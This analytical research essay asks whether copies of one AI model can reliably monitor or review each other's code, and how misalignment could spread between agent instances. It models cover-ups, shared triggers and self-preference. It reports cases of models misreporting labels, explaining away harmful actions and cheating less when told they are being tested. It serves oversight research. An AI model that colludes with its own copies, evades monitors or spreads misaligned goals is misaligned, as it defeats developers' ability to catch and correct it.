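The formula also applies when one model both writes and reviews code. For each code change, let θ₁ be the chance that the author misbehaves, given everything in its context, and θ₂ the chance that the reviewer covers for it, given what the reviewer reads. The reviewer's usefulness as a check depends on whether the tasks that lead the author to misbehave also give the reviewer material that leads it to cover for the author.

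Often the reviewing copy won't encounter what triggered the misbehaviour in the first copy. The reviewer of the login program doesn't see the engineer's exact wording or the hours of failed attempts, and several of the known triggers were in that kind of material, such as a formatting instruction in the prompt or a task with no permitted solution. The Mythos 5 incident is encouraging because fresh instances recognised far more of the signs of a real system than the instance that had been working for hours. But each fresh instance saw only one output. An instance that read the whole transcript might have taken in the evidence but also accepted the same excuses.

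A monitor usually has to read some of the transcript, which may expose it to the trigger. Anthropic runs two kinds of monitor on Mythos Preview's internal traffic. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while the other also reads what the agent received. The second can better judge whether an action was authorised, because it can see, for example, any instruction to delete a database. A copy of the agent's model used as this second monitor would also see the strange instruction or the quarrel with management that triggered the agent's misalignment.

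Withholding the prompt may reduce detection less than expected. On conversations from SHADE-Arena, a test in which models attempt a hidden side task, Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 96 percent of a set chosen for stealthiness. The fuller monitor flagged 97 percent of attempts in which the agent reasoned at length. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ. Both monitors could also read the agent's reasoning, which often reveals a plan. On synthetic examples made from a single output, the output-only monitor caught only 72 percent.

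Withholding the prompt from the reviewer doesn't reliably remove the trigger, because agents quote files and restate instructions in their work. In the finetuning experiments, one trigger was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, so a reviewer would see that format in any answer that followed the instruction. A developer can also give the reviewer only the finished change, after a program has standardised its layout and removed the comments. That would probably stop many accidental triggers, but not one that lies in the substance of the work, such as code that controls who may log in.

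There is some evidence that reading a transcript can lead a model to continue the behaviour it records. Anthropic reports that an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a partly finished piece of AI research in which the agent had already taken small steps to undermine the work. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the undermining. However, it was carrying on with what looked like its own work. A monitor reads the same text as somebody else's work and has instructions to find fault with it, which should weaken the effect. Experiments could measure by how much with fairly little effort.

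### When monitoring is itself the trigger

The reviewer's role can also expose a model to triggers that it would not encounter as the author. The labelling study gave Mythos Preview a monitoring task, in which it read a transcript and reported on it. The model usually gave the wrong label when a correct one would help developers train away another model's ethical refusals. It made far fewer errors when the prompt attached that consequence to the other label, so judging by itself wasn't the trigger. But only a model acting as a judge would receive such a prompt, so testing it as a coder would not have revealed the problem.

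In the extreme case, a model might be honest in every other job but cover up for the author in every review. Its failures as a reviewer would be independent of the author's, because it would fail no matter who the author was or what the author had done, but it would be useless as a reviewer. Anthropic's condition therefore has to apply to reviewing specifically. The model must rarely be misaligned when it acts as a monitor, and those rare failures must not coincide with the author's.

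Anthropic looked for this problem in Mythos Preview by building a few scenarios in which a misaligned model, acting as a monitor, might be tempted to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself. It observed nothing concerning, but the samples were small and the scenarios probably not very realistic. A model had written them, and Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. Stronger evidence comes from the tens of hours that researchers spent reading transcripts that Claude models had already scored during training and testing. They selected a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. This is decent evidence against a monitor that routinely covers up bad behaviour, but much weaker evidence against one that does so only in rare kinds of case, which a random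 sample may miss.

### When a copy beats a weaker monitor

A same-model monitor that isn't perfectly independent is still worth using if it misses less than the alternative, which is usually a weaker trusted monitor.

Let c be the cover-up probability, the chance that the copy deliberately stays silent, given that the author is misbehaving. Let s be the chance that a copy which isn't covering up misses the harm by honest error. Out of all the harmful changes, the copy suppresses a share c on purpose. It reads the remaining 1 − c honestly and misses a share s of those. Its total miss rate is therefore:

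c + (1 − c)s

Let w be the trusted monitor's miss rate, on the assumption that it never covers up. The copy is better if c + (1 − c)s is less than w, which rearranges to:

c < (w − s)/(1 − s)

Suppose an honest copy misses 10 percent of harmful changes and the trusted monitor misses 40 percent, so the honest copy catches 90 percent and the trusted monitor catches 60 percent. A copy that sometimes covers up for the author is still the better monitor if it does so in fewer than one third (0.3/0.9) of the cases where the author misbehaves, because it still catches more than 60 percent of harmful changes.

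| Honest copy misses (s) | Trusted monitor misses (w) | Copy is better if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 37% |
| 10% | 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% |

A limit of one third may well be easy to meet for a model with an obscure trigger. But c is a conditional probability, which is easy to confuse with the overall rate of misalignment. A model that is misaligned on one input in 10,000 can still have a c of 1, if the trigger always reaches the reviewer and the reviewer always covers up. Rarer misalignment means that authors plant fewer back doors, but this helps equally with either monitor, so it doesn't affect which monitor is better.

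We can treat c as the chance that the trigger reaches the reviewer times the chance that a triggered reviewer stays silent. If triggered reviewers always stay silent, the copy wins in the example only if the trigger reaches it in fewer than a third of cases. If they stay silent only 30 percent of the time, the copy wins even when the trigger always reaches it. With a pervasive schemer, c could be close to 1 and the copy would catch almost nothing, so a developer who isn't sure which kind of misalignment it faces has to allow for that too.

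The value of w depends heavily on the kind of attack. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6, using the version of the fuller monitor in place by April, missed 7 percent of a set of hidden side tasks that Mythos Preview had completed successfully, and 13 percent of a harder benchmark. It missed nearly every attack when a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, used the best strategy they had found. If w is 7 percent, even a copy that never makes an honest mistake must have a c below 7 percent to be the better choice. A same-model monitor can help most where the weaker model struggles and a stronger one would not, which probably means catching subtle flaws in difficult work.

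A trusted monitor may not be entirely trustworthy either. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from the same developer, so both could have a trigger from shared training data. If the trusted monitor has cover-up probability d, the copy is better when (1 − c)(1 − s) is greater than (1 − d)(1 − w). Any d above zero raises the limit below which c must stay for the copy to be the better monitor.

The formula also treats all misses as equally bad. A copy that covers up in only a tenth of cases might do so in the most dangerous tenth, if the chance to do something important triggers this behavior. A developer should then compare the monitors on those cases alone, and may reach the opposite conclusion.

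If the budget allows, the simplest option is to run both monitors and have a person review any change that either one flags. The pair can't miss more than the trusted monitor would alone, whatever c is. At the break-even point in the example, each monitor misses 40 percent, and together they would miss 16 percent if their misses were independent. Running both also produces more false alarms, and if reviewers can read only a few dozen cases a week, these would soon take up the time needed for real ones.

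### Shared mistakes without collusion

The calculation above needs a value for s, and a copy's general skill at finding bugs can be a misleading guide to that value. If the author made a mistake because the model misunderstands something, the reviewer has the same misunderstanding and will miss the mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. It isn't collusion, because the reviewer hasn't recognised anything it could report.

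Language models very often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs.

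Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The judges gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially related ones, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. They gave too little credit to more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a correct answer to a question it gets wrong. The equivalent error for a weaker trusted monitor is to flag good code as suspicious because it doesn't understand it.

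Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as how much more two models agree than their accuracy would produce by chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible excess. All nine models they used as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a more accurate Llama model 67 percent. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, today's strongest models may be less useful for checking one another than we would expect of models from different developers.

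Adding monitors helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The standard formula divides the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Here k was 9 and ρ was 0.39, which gives 2.2. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1 percent of items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

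*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between copies and mixed groups for code. In the study, 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems, and groups of three voted. Mixed groups got 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from a single model got 27 percent. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Single-model groups were still slightly more reliable overall, at 92 percent against 90, probably because strong models contributed more of the programs that passed the initial screening. So a capable model checking itself can be more reliable than a more varied group of weaker models, which is the same trade-off as between s and w.

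Using the same model twice may be less of a problem in reviewing than in writing. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), which studies models as reviewers, 52.2 percent of all the findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both reviews, and the rest appeared in only one. A second reading by the same model can therefore turn up something new, though the model would presumably miss some flaws however many times it read.

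A developer can learn about s and w from these studies but very little about c, because the tests gave the models no evident reason to hide anything. The studies also apply more to accidents than to sabotage. An author that plants a back door understands the flaw, so an honest copy may well be able to recognise it, unless the author picks one it expects a copy to miss.

A developer can partly distinguish a shared blind spot from collusion by planting the same flaw in code written by a person and in code written by the model. If copies of the model miss the flaw in both, they probably have a blind spot. If they report it only in the person's code, a blind spot is unlikely to be the reason. They may be colluding, or they may simply prefer work that resembles their own.

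## What collusion requires, and which kinds partial misalignment rules out

To collude with an author that inserted a back door, a reviewer has to recognise that the author did something wrong, have a reason to hide this, and expect its silence to help. If any of these is missing, the reviewer either reports the back door or fails to recognise it, and neither is collusion.

A rough formula captures the reason and the expectation. Let V be how much the reviewer values the back door staying in the code, and g how much its silence raises the chance of that. Let p be the chance that somebody discovers the cover-up, and L what the reviewer would lose if they did. Silence is worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

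gV > pL

If a person reads every change carefully, g is small, because that person will probably find the back door anyway. If the reviewer is sure that the developer planted the back door as a test, g is zero and p is close to one, so even a committed schemer would report it. An aligned reviewer wants the back door gone, so V is negative and silence isn't worthwhile whatever the other quantities are. Partial misalignment matters for collusion because it can change V.

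Models don't necessarily weigh things up like this, and one might go easy on a copy of itself out of mere bias. The formula still helps identify why a reviewer might stay silent. The reviewer may have shared the author's goal from the start, or the author may have won it over during the review. The reviewer may also favour work that resembles its own, or whatever made the author misaligned may have made the reviewer misaligned too.

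### Supervisors who side with workers

Economists have a theory of collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise, and part of it applies to models. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) gives the classic account, in which an employer can't watch a worker directly and so hires a supervisor who can. In the working-paper version, Tirole (1985) imagines a production engineer who samples the pieces a worker has made and reports how many in the sample are faulty. The employer sees only that the pieces have arrived.

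If the employer could see every payment, it could pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report, so that the engineer gained nothing by lying. It could then cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. This fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. Suppose the worker loses $20 per reported fault and the engineer finds five. A clean report would save the worker $100, so the worker can offer the engineer $50 for one, and both end up better off at the employer's expense. In this extreme case, the engineer is useless and the employer would do better not to hire one. The engineer becomes useful again if the employer can observe something that depends on the true quality of the work and tie the engineer's pay to it.

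The secret rewards that colluders give each other are mostly favours rather than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their workers in a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly. People can exchange favours more easily when they deal with each other for years. Tirole thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and use civil servants who move between posts.

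Some of these remedies are easy to apply to models. A developer can use a new instance for every review, with no memory of earlier ones, so that an author can't do the reviewer a favour and have it returned later. The developer can also plant flaws in known places and judge the reviewer by whether it reports them.

The theory's assumptions about motives fit models badly. Tirole's supervisor cares only about income, so it won't lie without a bribe. If the author and reviewer are copies of a pervasive schemer, the reviewer needs no bribe because it already wants the author to succeed. Replacing the reviewer doesn't help, since the replacement has the same goal. An aligned reviewer should be harder to corrupt than Tirole's supervisor. A false report would harm something it values even if nobody found out, and an author that can offer only favours has little to compensate it with.

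A supervisor can also help a worker by not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. A reviewer does something similar if it avoids opening the file where it expects a problem. It would never have recognised any misbehaviour, so a developer would find no suppressed finding in its reasoning and would learn more from a log of the files it opened.

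### A goal that every copy already has

The collusion that worst-case designs guard against requires no contact between the copies. A pervasive schemer has the same goal as author and as reviewer, so V is positive before the review begins.

Partial misalignment rules out this collusion only if the model isn't misaligned in the reviewing context. Suppose a model is misaligned when it has spent hours on a task it can't finish by permitted means. A reviewer with a short, finished change in front of it isn't in that situation, so it has no reason to collude. But suppose the model is misaligned whenever it handles code that controls access to its developer's servers. The reviewer of the login program handles that code too. The misalignment is still partial, but on this program the two copies can collude as readily as two copies of a model that schemes in every context.

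The labelling study by Lynch and colleagues comes close to a real example, because Mythos Preview misreported another model's ethical refusals without having contacted or bargained with it. The most likely explanation is that Mythos Preview valued such refusals itself and saw the judging task as a chance to protect them. Many people would sympathise with that motive, but a developer can't rely on a reviewer that misreports for a good cause, because the developer doesn't choose which causes the reviewer will misreport for.

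Even a reviewer that shares the coder's goal has to work out whether strange code serves that goal or is a mistake. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 probably couldn't reconstruct a complex sabotage plan often and consistently without being easy to detect, because it was too weak at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. This weakness gives some protection against schemes that need many instances to play different parts, but much less against a reviewer that stays silent, which needs only a habit of not reporting copies of itself.

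### Whether identical agents can coordinate without talking

Two copies of a schemer can coordinate without communicating if each can predict what the other will do. Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) describes two people in separate rooms. Each can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each also receives a million if the other leaves the thousand. They get a million each if both leave the thousand and only a thousand each if both take it, but whatever one does, the other is a thousand better off taking the money. Lewis held that each should take the thousand even if the two think so much alike that either one's choice reliably predicts the other's, because neither choice causes the other.

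The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the opposite conclusion in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that two people who reason identically will reach the same answer, so either both will take the money or both will leave it, and each should choose the better of these two outcomes. He called this superrationality. He also had twenty friends play a similar game, in which each made a single choice that counted against all nineteen others. If everyone had cooperated, each would have won $57. Fourteen refused to cooperate and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each.

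Instances of one model are much more alike than Hofstadter's friends were, and a developer can't rule out that they would reason superrationally, as he did. But superrationality only gives an agent grounds to expect that its copy will decide as it does, not a reason to want what the copy wants. Mutual restraint in Lewis's game gets both players the money they want, but silence in the code review gets the author its back door and leaves an aligned reviewer with a compromised login program.

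Suppose each copy does whatever best serves its own goal, assuming that a copy in the same position would do the same. The author's goal is to keep the back door, so it hides it, while the reviewer's goal is a secure program, so it reports what it finds. The same decision rule leads them to opposite actions because their goals differ. Their similarity may even help the reviewer, which can consider where it would hide a back door and look there first.

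Copies with different bad goals might still cover for each other if both expected to need it, much as Lewis's players can each gain from the other's restraint. But a reviewer that doesn't intend to misbehave has no use for that protection. It would stay silent only if silence served something it wants, and deciding in the same way as the other copy doesn't give it such a goal.

A partly misaligned author could easily misjudge whether its reviewer will cover for it. If it predicts the reviewer by asking what it would do itself, it will expect silence, and may then submit its back door to a copy that reports it. If it reasons more carefully, it will see that it can't count on the copy. If an honest copy catches 90 percent of harmful changes, as in the earlier figures, a reviewer that covers up one time in ten would still catch 81 percent, which should discourage an author that cares about getting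 caught. A pervasive schemer that knows its reviewer is a copy has much less to fear.

### Deals and appeals during the review

Something the author writes might still persuade an initially honest reviewer to collude. The author could leave a comment in the code arguing that the back door is justified, or offer something in return for silence.

Partial misalignment makes a bargain less likely to work, because the author has to offer something the reviewer wants, and an aligned reviewer mostly wants the back door not to have been written. An appeal to the reviewer's values is more worrying. The author might write that the back door protects users from an abusive manager, and the labelling study suggests that at least some models will distort a report for a cause they care about. The reviewer could therefore collude in this way without having a misaligned goal in any ordinary sense. A reviewer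 with strong ethical commitments and too much confidence in its own judgement might be easier to persuade than one that simply reports what it finds.

Many of the author's appeals to the reviewer would be lies. If the author writes that the security team has approved the back door and the reviewer believes it, the reviewer has made a mistake rather than colluded, because it hasn't recognised any misbehaviour. The remedy is to let the reviewer check such claims against a record that the author can't edit. A message might also bring out misalignment in the reviewer, in which case the misalignment has spread.

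Copies could signal to each other without a human reader noticing. Anthropic saw no sign of hidden reasoning in Opus 4.6's text and thought the model was unlikely to be able to pass complex plans to other instances this way, though it had no direct evidence about coded content in the model's output generally. Collusion also requires the recipient to cooperate. An aligned reviewer that understood a signal would have strong evidence of misconduct, and could report it along with the back door.

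A developer can also make it harder for the author to persuade the reviewer. A program that strips comments from the code before review, to keep out accidental triggers, removes most of the author's arguments as well. But the reviewer also loses honest explanations, so it will probably raise more false alarms about code that is odd for a good reason.

### Favouritism towards a copy's work

Models often rate their own work more highly than work by people or other models, which researchers call self-preference. Partial misalignment doesn't rule this out, because self-preference doesn't depend on a misaligned goal and can occur even in a model that is aligned in every context.

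Most self-preference isn't strictly collusion, because the reviewer may sincerely think its own work is better. It becomes collusion if the reviewer sees that something is wrong and lets it pass because a copy wrote it. The result for the developer is much the same either way. For example, a reviewer might rate how suspicious a change looks from 0 to 10 and flag anything at 6 or above. If it unwittingly takes a point off for code in its own style, it will let through flaws it would otherwise have rated between 6 and 7, but it will still flag a blatant back door rated 9. Favouritism therefore helps most with sabotage that could pass for an ordinary mistake, which is the kind a careful author would choose.

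*LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a paper from the time of GPT-4, measures the effect by having a model score summaries from 1 to 5 and comparing the score it gives its own summary with the score it gives another model's. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3 and Claude 2's summary 2, Claude 2's share of the total would be 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. If the summaries were equally good, an unbiased judge would give each a share of 0.5. GPT-4 was also much better than two weaker models at recognising which summaries it had written. A reviewer with this ability can recognise a copy's work without being told who wrote it.

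A share below 0.5 could simply mean that GPT-4 wrote the better summary. To establish bias, researchers need some independent judgement of quality.

Anthropic tested three of its models for self-preference and used the results in February as indirect evidence against collusion. Sonnet 4.5 showed modest self-preference on qualitative, ambiguous judgements, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively none. The main weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that the test explicitly told the models they were grading their own work, which doesn't happen in real use. This information may lead a model to grade more carefully, but that care won't help if the model favours a familiar style without recognising why.

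Self-preference can have two sources. A model may favour work because it is its own, or it may have poor judgment about a certain kind of work, both when producing it and when assessing it. The second would be a shared blind spot, of the kind that makes two copies miss the same bug. Either would make a copy a lenient reviewer, but if the developer could disguise who wrote the work, that would remove only the first.

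Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse. Anthropic's three scores might suggest that self-preference fades as models improve, but given this finding, the low scores for the Opus models may reflect something particular about their training or about the test. A developer would need to measure self-preference again for each new model, on unlabelled work of the kind the model will review.

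### One trigger, two misaligned copies

The collusion most characteristic of partial misalignment happens when the same trigger reaches both the copy of the model that writes the work and the copy that reviews it. Neither copy needs a bad goal beforehand, and neither needs to persuade the other.

In April, Anthropic concluded that a model with context-dependent misalignment could coordinate across contexts only if the misaligned behaviour had significant control over what later contexts contained, or if the same triggers were reliably present in many similar contexts. Code review partly meets the first condition, because the author writes most of what the reviewer reads. It meets the second if the trigger is in something every author and reviewer sees, such as a standard code template.

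But a triggered reviewer won't necessarily stay silent. It still has to recognise the back door and have a reason to protect it, and much of the misalignment researchers have produced isn't that goal-directed. The models Betley's group trained on insecure code showed general malice rather than loyalty to other copies. A reviewer in that state might approve the back door or report it. Copies that acquire a specific goal from the trigger would be more dangerous, because they would share that goal.

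Recklessness would produce a different failure. Mythos 5 was so intent on finishing its task that it explained away evidence that it was attacking real systems. An equally reckless reviewer might find the author's excuse convincing. The reviewer would not be hiding anything, and a developer who inspected its reasoning would see a sincere argument that the change was acceptable.

Researchers could test this by using one of the models with known triggers as a reviewer. They could give it the same flawed code with and without the trigger, and count how often it noticed the flaw while reasoning but left it out of its report. This would directly estimate how often a triggered reviewer covers up a flaw, one of the two quantities that make up c.

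### Anthropic's checks for collusion

Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to grade and monitor other Claude models while it trained and tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it had to consider whether the graders might have been protecting the models they graded. It judged this unlikely in both its February and April reports, based on much the same evidence.

Its best evidence is that researchers spent tens of hours rereading scored transcripts, some picked at random, and found no signs of tampering. This reading didn't cover every test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reviewed only a handful of model-graded transcripts from SHADE-Arena.

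A random sample of transcripts is less informative about collusion than its size suggests, because a monitor can cover up misbehaviour only in transcripts that contain some. Suppose researchers read 1,000 random transcripts and one in a hundred contains serious misbehaviour, which gives them ten chances to catch a cover-up. If the monitor covers up 26 percent of the time, there is still about a one-in-twenty chance that it does so in none of the ten. The researchers could learn more in the same time by concentrating on cases where they already know that a model misbehaved.

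The small honeypot tests, which tempted a monitor to overlook another instance's bad behaviour, examine collusion more directly. Anthropic saw nothing concerning from either model, but other Claude models did most of the grading, with Opus 4.5 grading Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 grading Mythos Preview. Using an older model avoids having a model judge whether it colludes with itself, but the models are closely related. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's training began with supervised learning on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models. An inclination to protect other Claude models could therefore have passed to both the grader and the model being graded.

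Honeypots also work only if the model doesn't realise it is being tested, since a schemer has no reason to protect a back door that the developer already knows about. Anthropic's scenarios were probably not very realistic, and newer models may be harder to fool. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a honeypot saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work tentative, and it tested cheating on a task rather than covering for a copy. If monitors react in the same way, a clean honeypot result will be weak evidence of how they behave in reviews they believe are real.

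Anthropic also read some of its monitors' written reasoning and concluded that they had not failed to report information they noticed. This is the most relevant check, because collusion is a gap between what a monitor notices and what it reports. But the monitors were instances of Opus 4.6, not copies of Mythos Preview, so the result is only weak evidence about same-model monitoring. In February, Anthropic had also expressed little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning fully shows how the model reached its answer. It argued that a model can't do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about something it never writes down. That makes hidden, elaborate plots less likely, but a monitor may not need many steps to decide to leave one line out of a report.

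A few honeypots and a sample of ordinary transcripts may not include an unusual trigger or an unusually persuasive appeal, so these checks provide little evidence about cover-ups that depend on either. A developer who wants to use a copy of the model as a monitor has to make assumptions about those cases, and the assumptions differ by kind of collusion.

| Source of the collusion | Effect of partial misalignment | Assumption needed to dismiss it |
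|---|---|---|
| A goal that all copies share in advance | Excludes it only if reviewing lies outside the misaligned contexts | The model has no goal worth hiding things for when it reviews this kind of work |
| A deal or appeal made during the review | Makes it less likely | Nothing the author can put in front of an aligned reviewer will persuade it to hide what it has found |
| Favouritism towards a copy's work | Leaves it untouched | The reviewer judges a copy's work as strictly as anyone else's, even when nobody has said who wrote it |
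| The same trigger acting on both copies | Leaves it untouched | The author's trigger doesn't reach the reviewer, or a triggered reviewer still reports what it sees |

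## How misalignment can spread from one context to others

Others besides the reviewer read an author's work. The agent that speeds up the login program might leave notes for whoever takes over the job, and at a company that uses agents heavily, that will often be another copy of the same model. Suppose something in the first agent's context triggered misalignment, and the agent decided that the company's security rules didn't apply to this project. If it wrote that decision in its notes, the next agent would have the decision in its context from the start, even without encountering the original trigger.

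For this reason, the fraction of inputs on which a developer finds misalignment before deployment may not hold afterwards. Ordinary use changes the mix of inputs, though not the model itself or its tendencies on any particular input. Testers choose most of what a model reads before deployment. Once it is in use, its instances read shared code, memory files (text that an agent saves for later sessions) and summaries of earlier work, much of it written by other instances. An input that almost never came up in testing can become common if instances keep reproducing it.

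Developers already know that real use can reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model trained for very long tasks, found new kinds of failure, and suspended access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring. Agents increasingly work in places where misalignment could spread from one context to another, although that isn't what happened in this case. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts many more interactions between agents, including in shared codebases, while existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

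### Why ambitious goals would tend to propagate

The AI safety group Redwood Research thinks this spread is the most likely way for a mostly benign model to become dangerous in the near future. Its May 2026 post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls the end state consistent adversarial misalignment, in which instances throughout a deployment reliably work against their developer. A model that started out partly misaligned would then be about as dangerous as a pervasive schemer.

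A schemer that acquires its goal in training has to hide it through nearly all of its training and testing, which takes a lot of skill. A model whose misalignment spreads during deployment needs less skill, because it has no such goal to hide during testing. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that becomes ambitious only when given an unusually ambitious real-world task, where it might gain more computing power or influence people's decisions. Few tests resemble such a task, so the model could pass them all honestly.

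Suppose one instance comes to want a large, long-term result, such as lasting control over part of the company's computers. It can't achieve much in one session, so it has a reason to pass the goal on to other instances, which would then work toward it too. Redwood Research calls such goals sticky. A habit of sloppy testing might also spread if later instances imitate what they read, but an instance with that habit has no reason to recruit others to it. So ambitious goals should spread faster than the other odd goals and habits that instances pick up.

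An instance could pass a goal on by accident, through code or web pages that other instances read, or deliberately, for instance by altering their standing instructions. Redwood Research's real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X. This is fairly weak support for the argument about ambition, since a persona isn't a long-term goal. The copies of Grok also shared a model, so some may have taken up the name without being influenced by the others' posts.

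Redwood Research thought the full scenario was still quite unlikely for the models of May 2026. They were too unreliable and too bad at stealth and long-term planning, though Redwood expected this to change.

### How far one case would spread

A simple branching model, of the kind used for epidemics, makes the dispute easier to follow. Let R be the average number of further contexts that each affected context affects. One case leads to R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is:

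1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The table shows what this does to a model that, before deployment, was misaligned in one context out of 100,000.

| R | Total cases from one | Share of contexts affected in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the predicted number of cases. A developer who thinks R is 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect half as many cases as actually occur.

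If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of contexts or somebody stops it. It can also die out early by luck. If the number of contexts each case affects follows a Poisson distribution, an outbreak that starts from one case dies out on its own about 42 percent of the time when R is 1.5 and 20 percent when R is 2. A developer who has seen one outbreak die out therefore can't conclude that R is below 1.

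R depends on both the model and how a company connects its agents. Suppose 40 instances read what an affected instance writes, and each has a 2 percent chance of being affected. R is then 0.8, and one case leads to five in total. If the company connects 80 instances to the same notes, R rises to 1.6, although the model is no more susceptible. A monitor that removes harmful text before anyone reads it lowers R in proportion to the share it removes. With 80 instances, it would have to remove more than 37.5 percent of the harmful text to bring R below 1.

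The model leaves out a lot. It treats R as constant, although people would presumably react to an outbreak. R is also an average, which hides large differences between contexts. Most notes have a handful of readers, but an instruction file that every agent loads might have thousands.

### Anthropic's case that people would notice

Anthropic addressed this problem in February, in its report on Opus 4.6. It considered what could happen if an instance of Claude Code, its coding tool, came across information that triggered misalignment. The instance would be very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context, so it would have to involve other contexts. It could push code, send internal messages or ask users to post things online. All of these channels carry plain text, which automatic monitors or employees watch.

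Anthropic argued that at least one person would probably come across a large piece of such text if it reached hundreds of instances over a few days. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company would probably have time to intervene. The first attempts to spread a plan or a trigger might also fail, or cause erratic behaviour that is easy to notice.

This argument holds even if R is not below 1, provided somebody notices the outbreak while it is still small enough to stop. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitoring of Claude Code covered at least 10 percent of most users' prompts. If a monitor has an independent 10 percent chance of reading each affected context, and always recognises the problem, it has a 65 percent chance of catching at least one case among the first ten and a 99.5 percent chance among the first 50. If it recognises only one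 case in five, the chance among the first 50 falls to 64 percent. The argument is therefore strong when the spread is wide and blatant, but much weaker when it is narrow or hard to recognise.

The risk also depends on how fast misalignment spreads. Anthropic supposes that the spread would take a few days but doesn't give much reason to expect this. If R is 2 and each round takes a day, one case grows to about 2,000 in ten days. If each round takes an hour, the same growth takes ten hours and could happen overnight.

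The claim about clumsy first attempts will probably hold up least well as models improve, because it depends directly on the model's limits. Anthropic made a similar claim about Mythos Preview in its April report. In a passage that Redwood Research quotes, Anthropic wrote that planning ways around its monitoring seemed to require more care and strategic skill than the model usually showed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected this barrier to disappear soon. The claim that one context isn't enough to cause a catastrophe also weakens as models take on longer jobs with more access.

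People will still be able to read plain text when models are more capable, but they may not recognise its effects. Redwood Research raises the possibility that agents pass on dispositions through text that never mentions those dispositions. It calls this speculative, and expects that anything serious spreading this way among current models would show in their behaviour. Developers may also stop using plain text for their own reasons, by letting agents store memories as numbers or by continuing to train a model while it is in use.

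The developer mostly decides whether anyone monitors the channels, and Anthropic's monitoring has improved. According to the February report, automatic monitors did not cover some internal uses or any external ones, and nobody had tested the monitoring system from end to end. Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent use.

But the company can only watch channels it knows about. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts were public and in plain text, yet this channel wasn't on Anthropic's list.

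A developer might instead argue that if there were no attempts at spread in earlier deployments, a slightly more capable model in similar settings shouldn't make one either. Redwood Research considers this argument somewhat reasonable but weak, because it expects growing ability to be what makes spread possible. The branching model supports this objection. A small improvement that raises R from 0.9 to 1.1 would be hard to notice in any single interaction, but outbreaks that previously averaged ten cases could then grow without a fixed limit.

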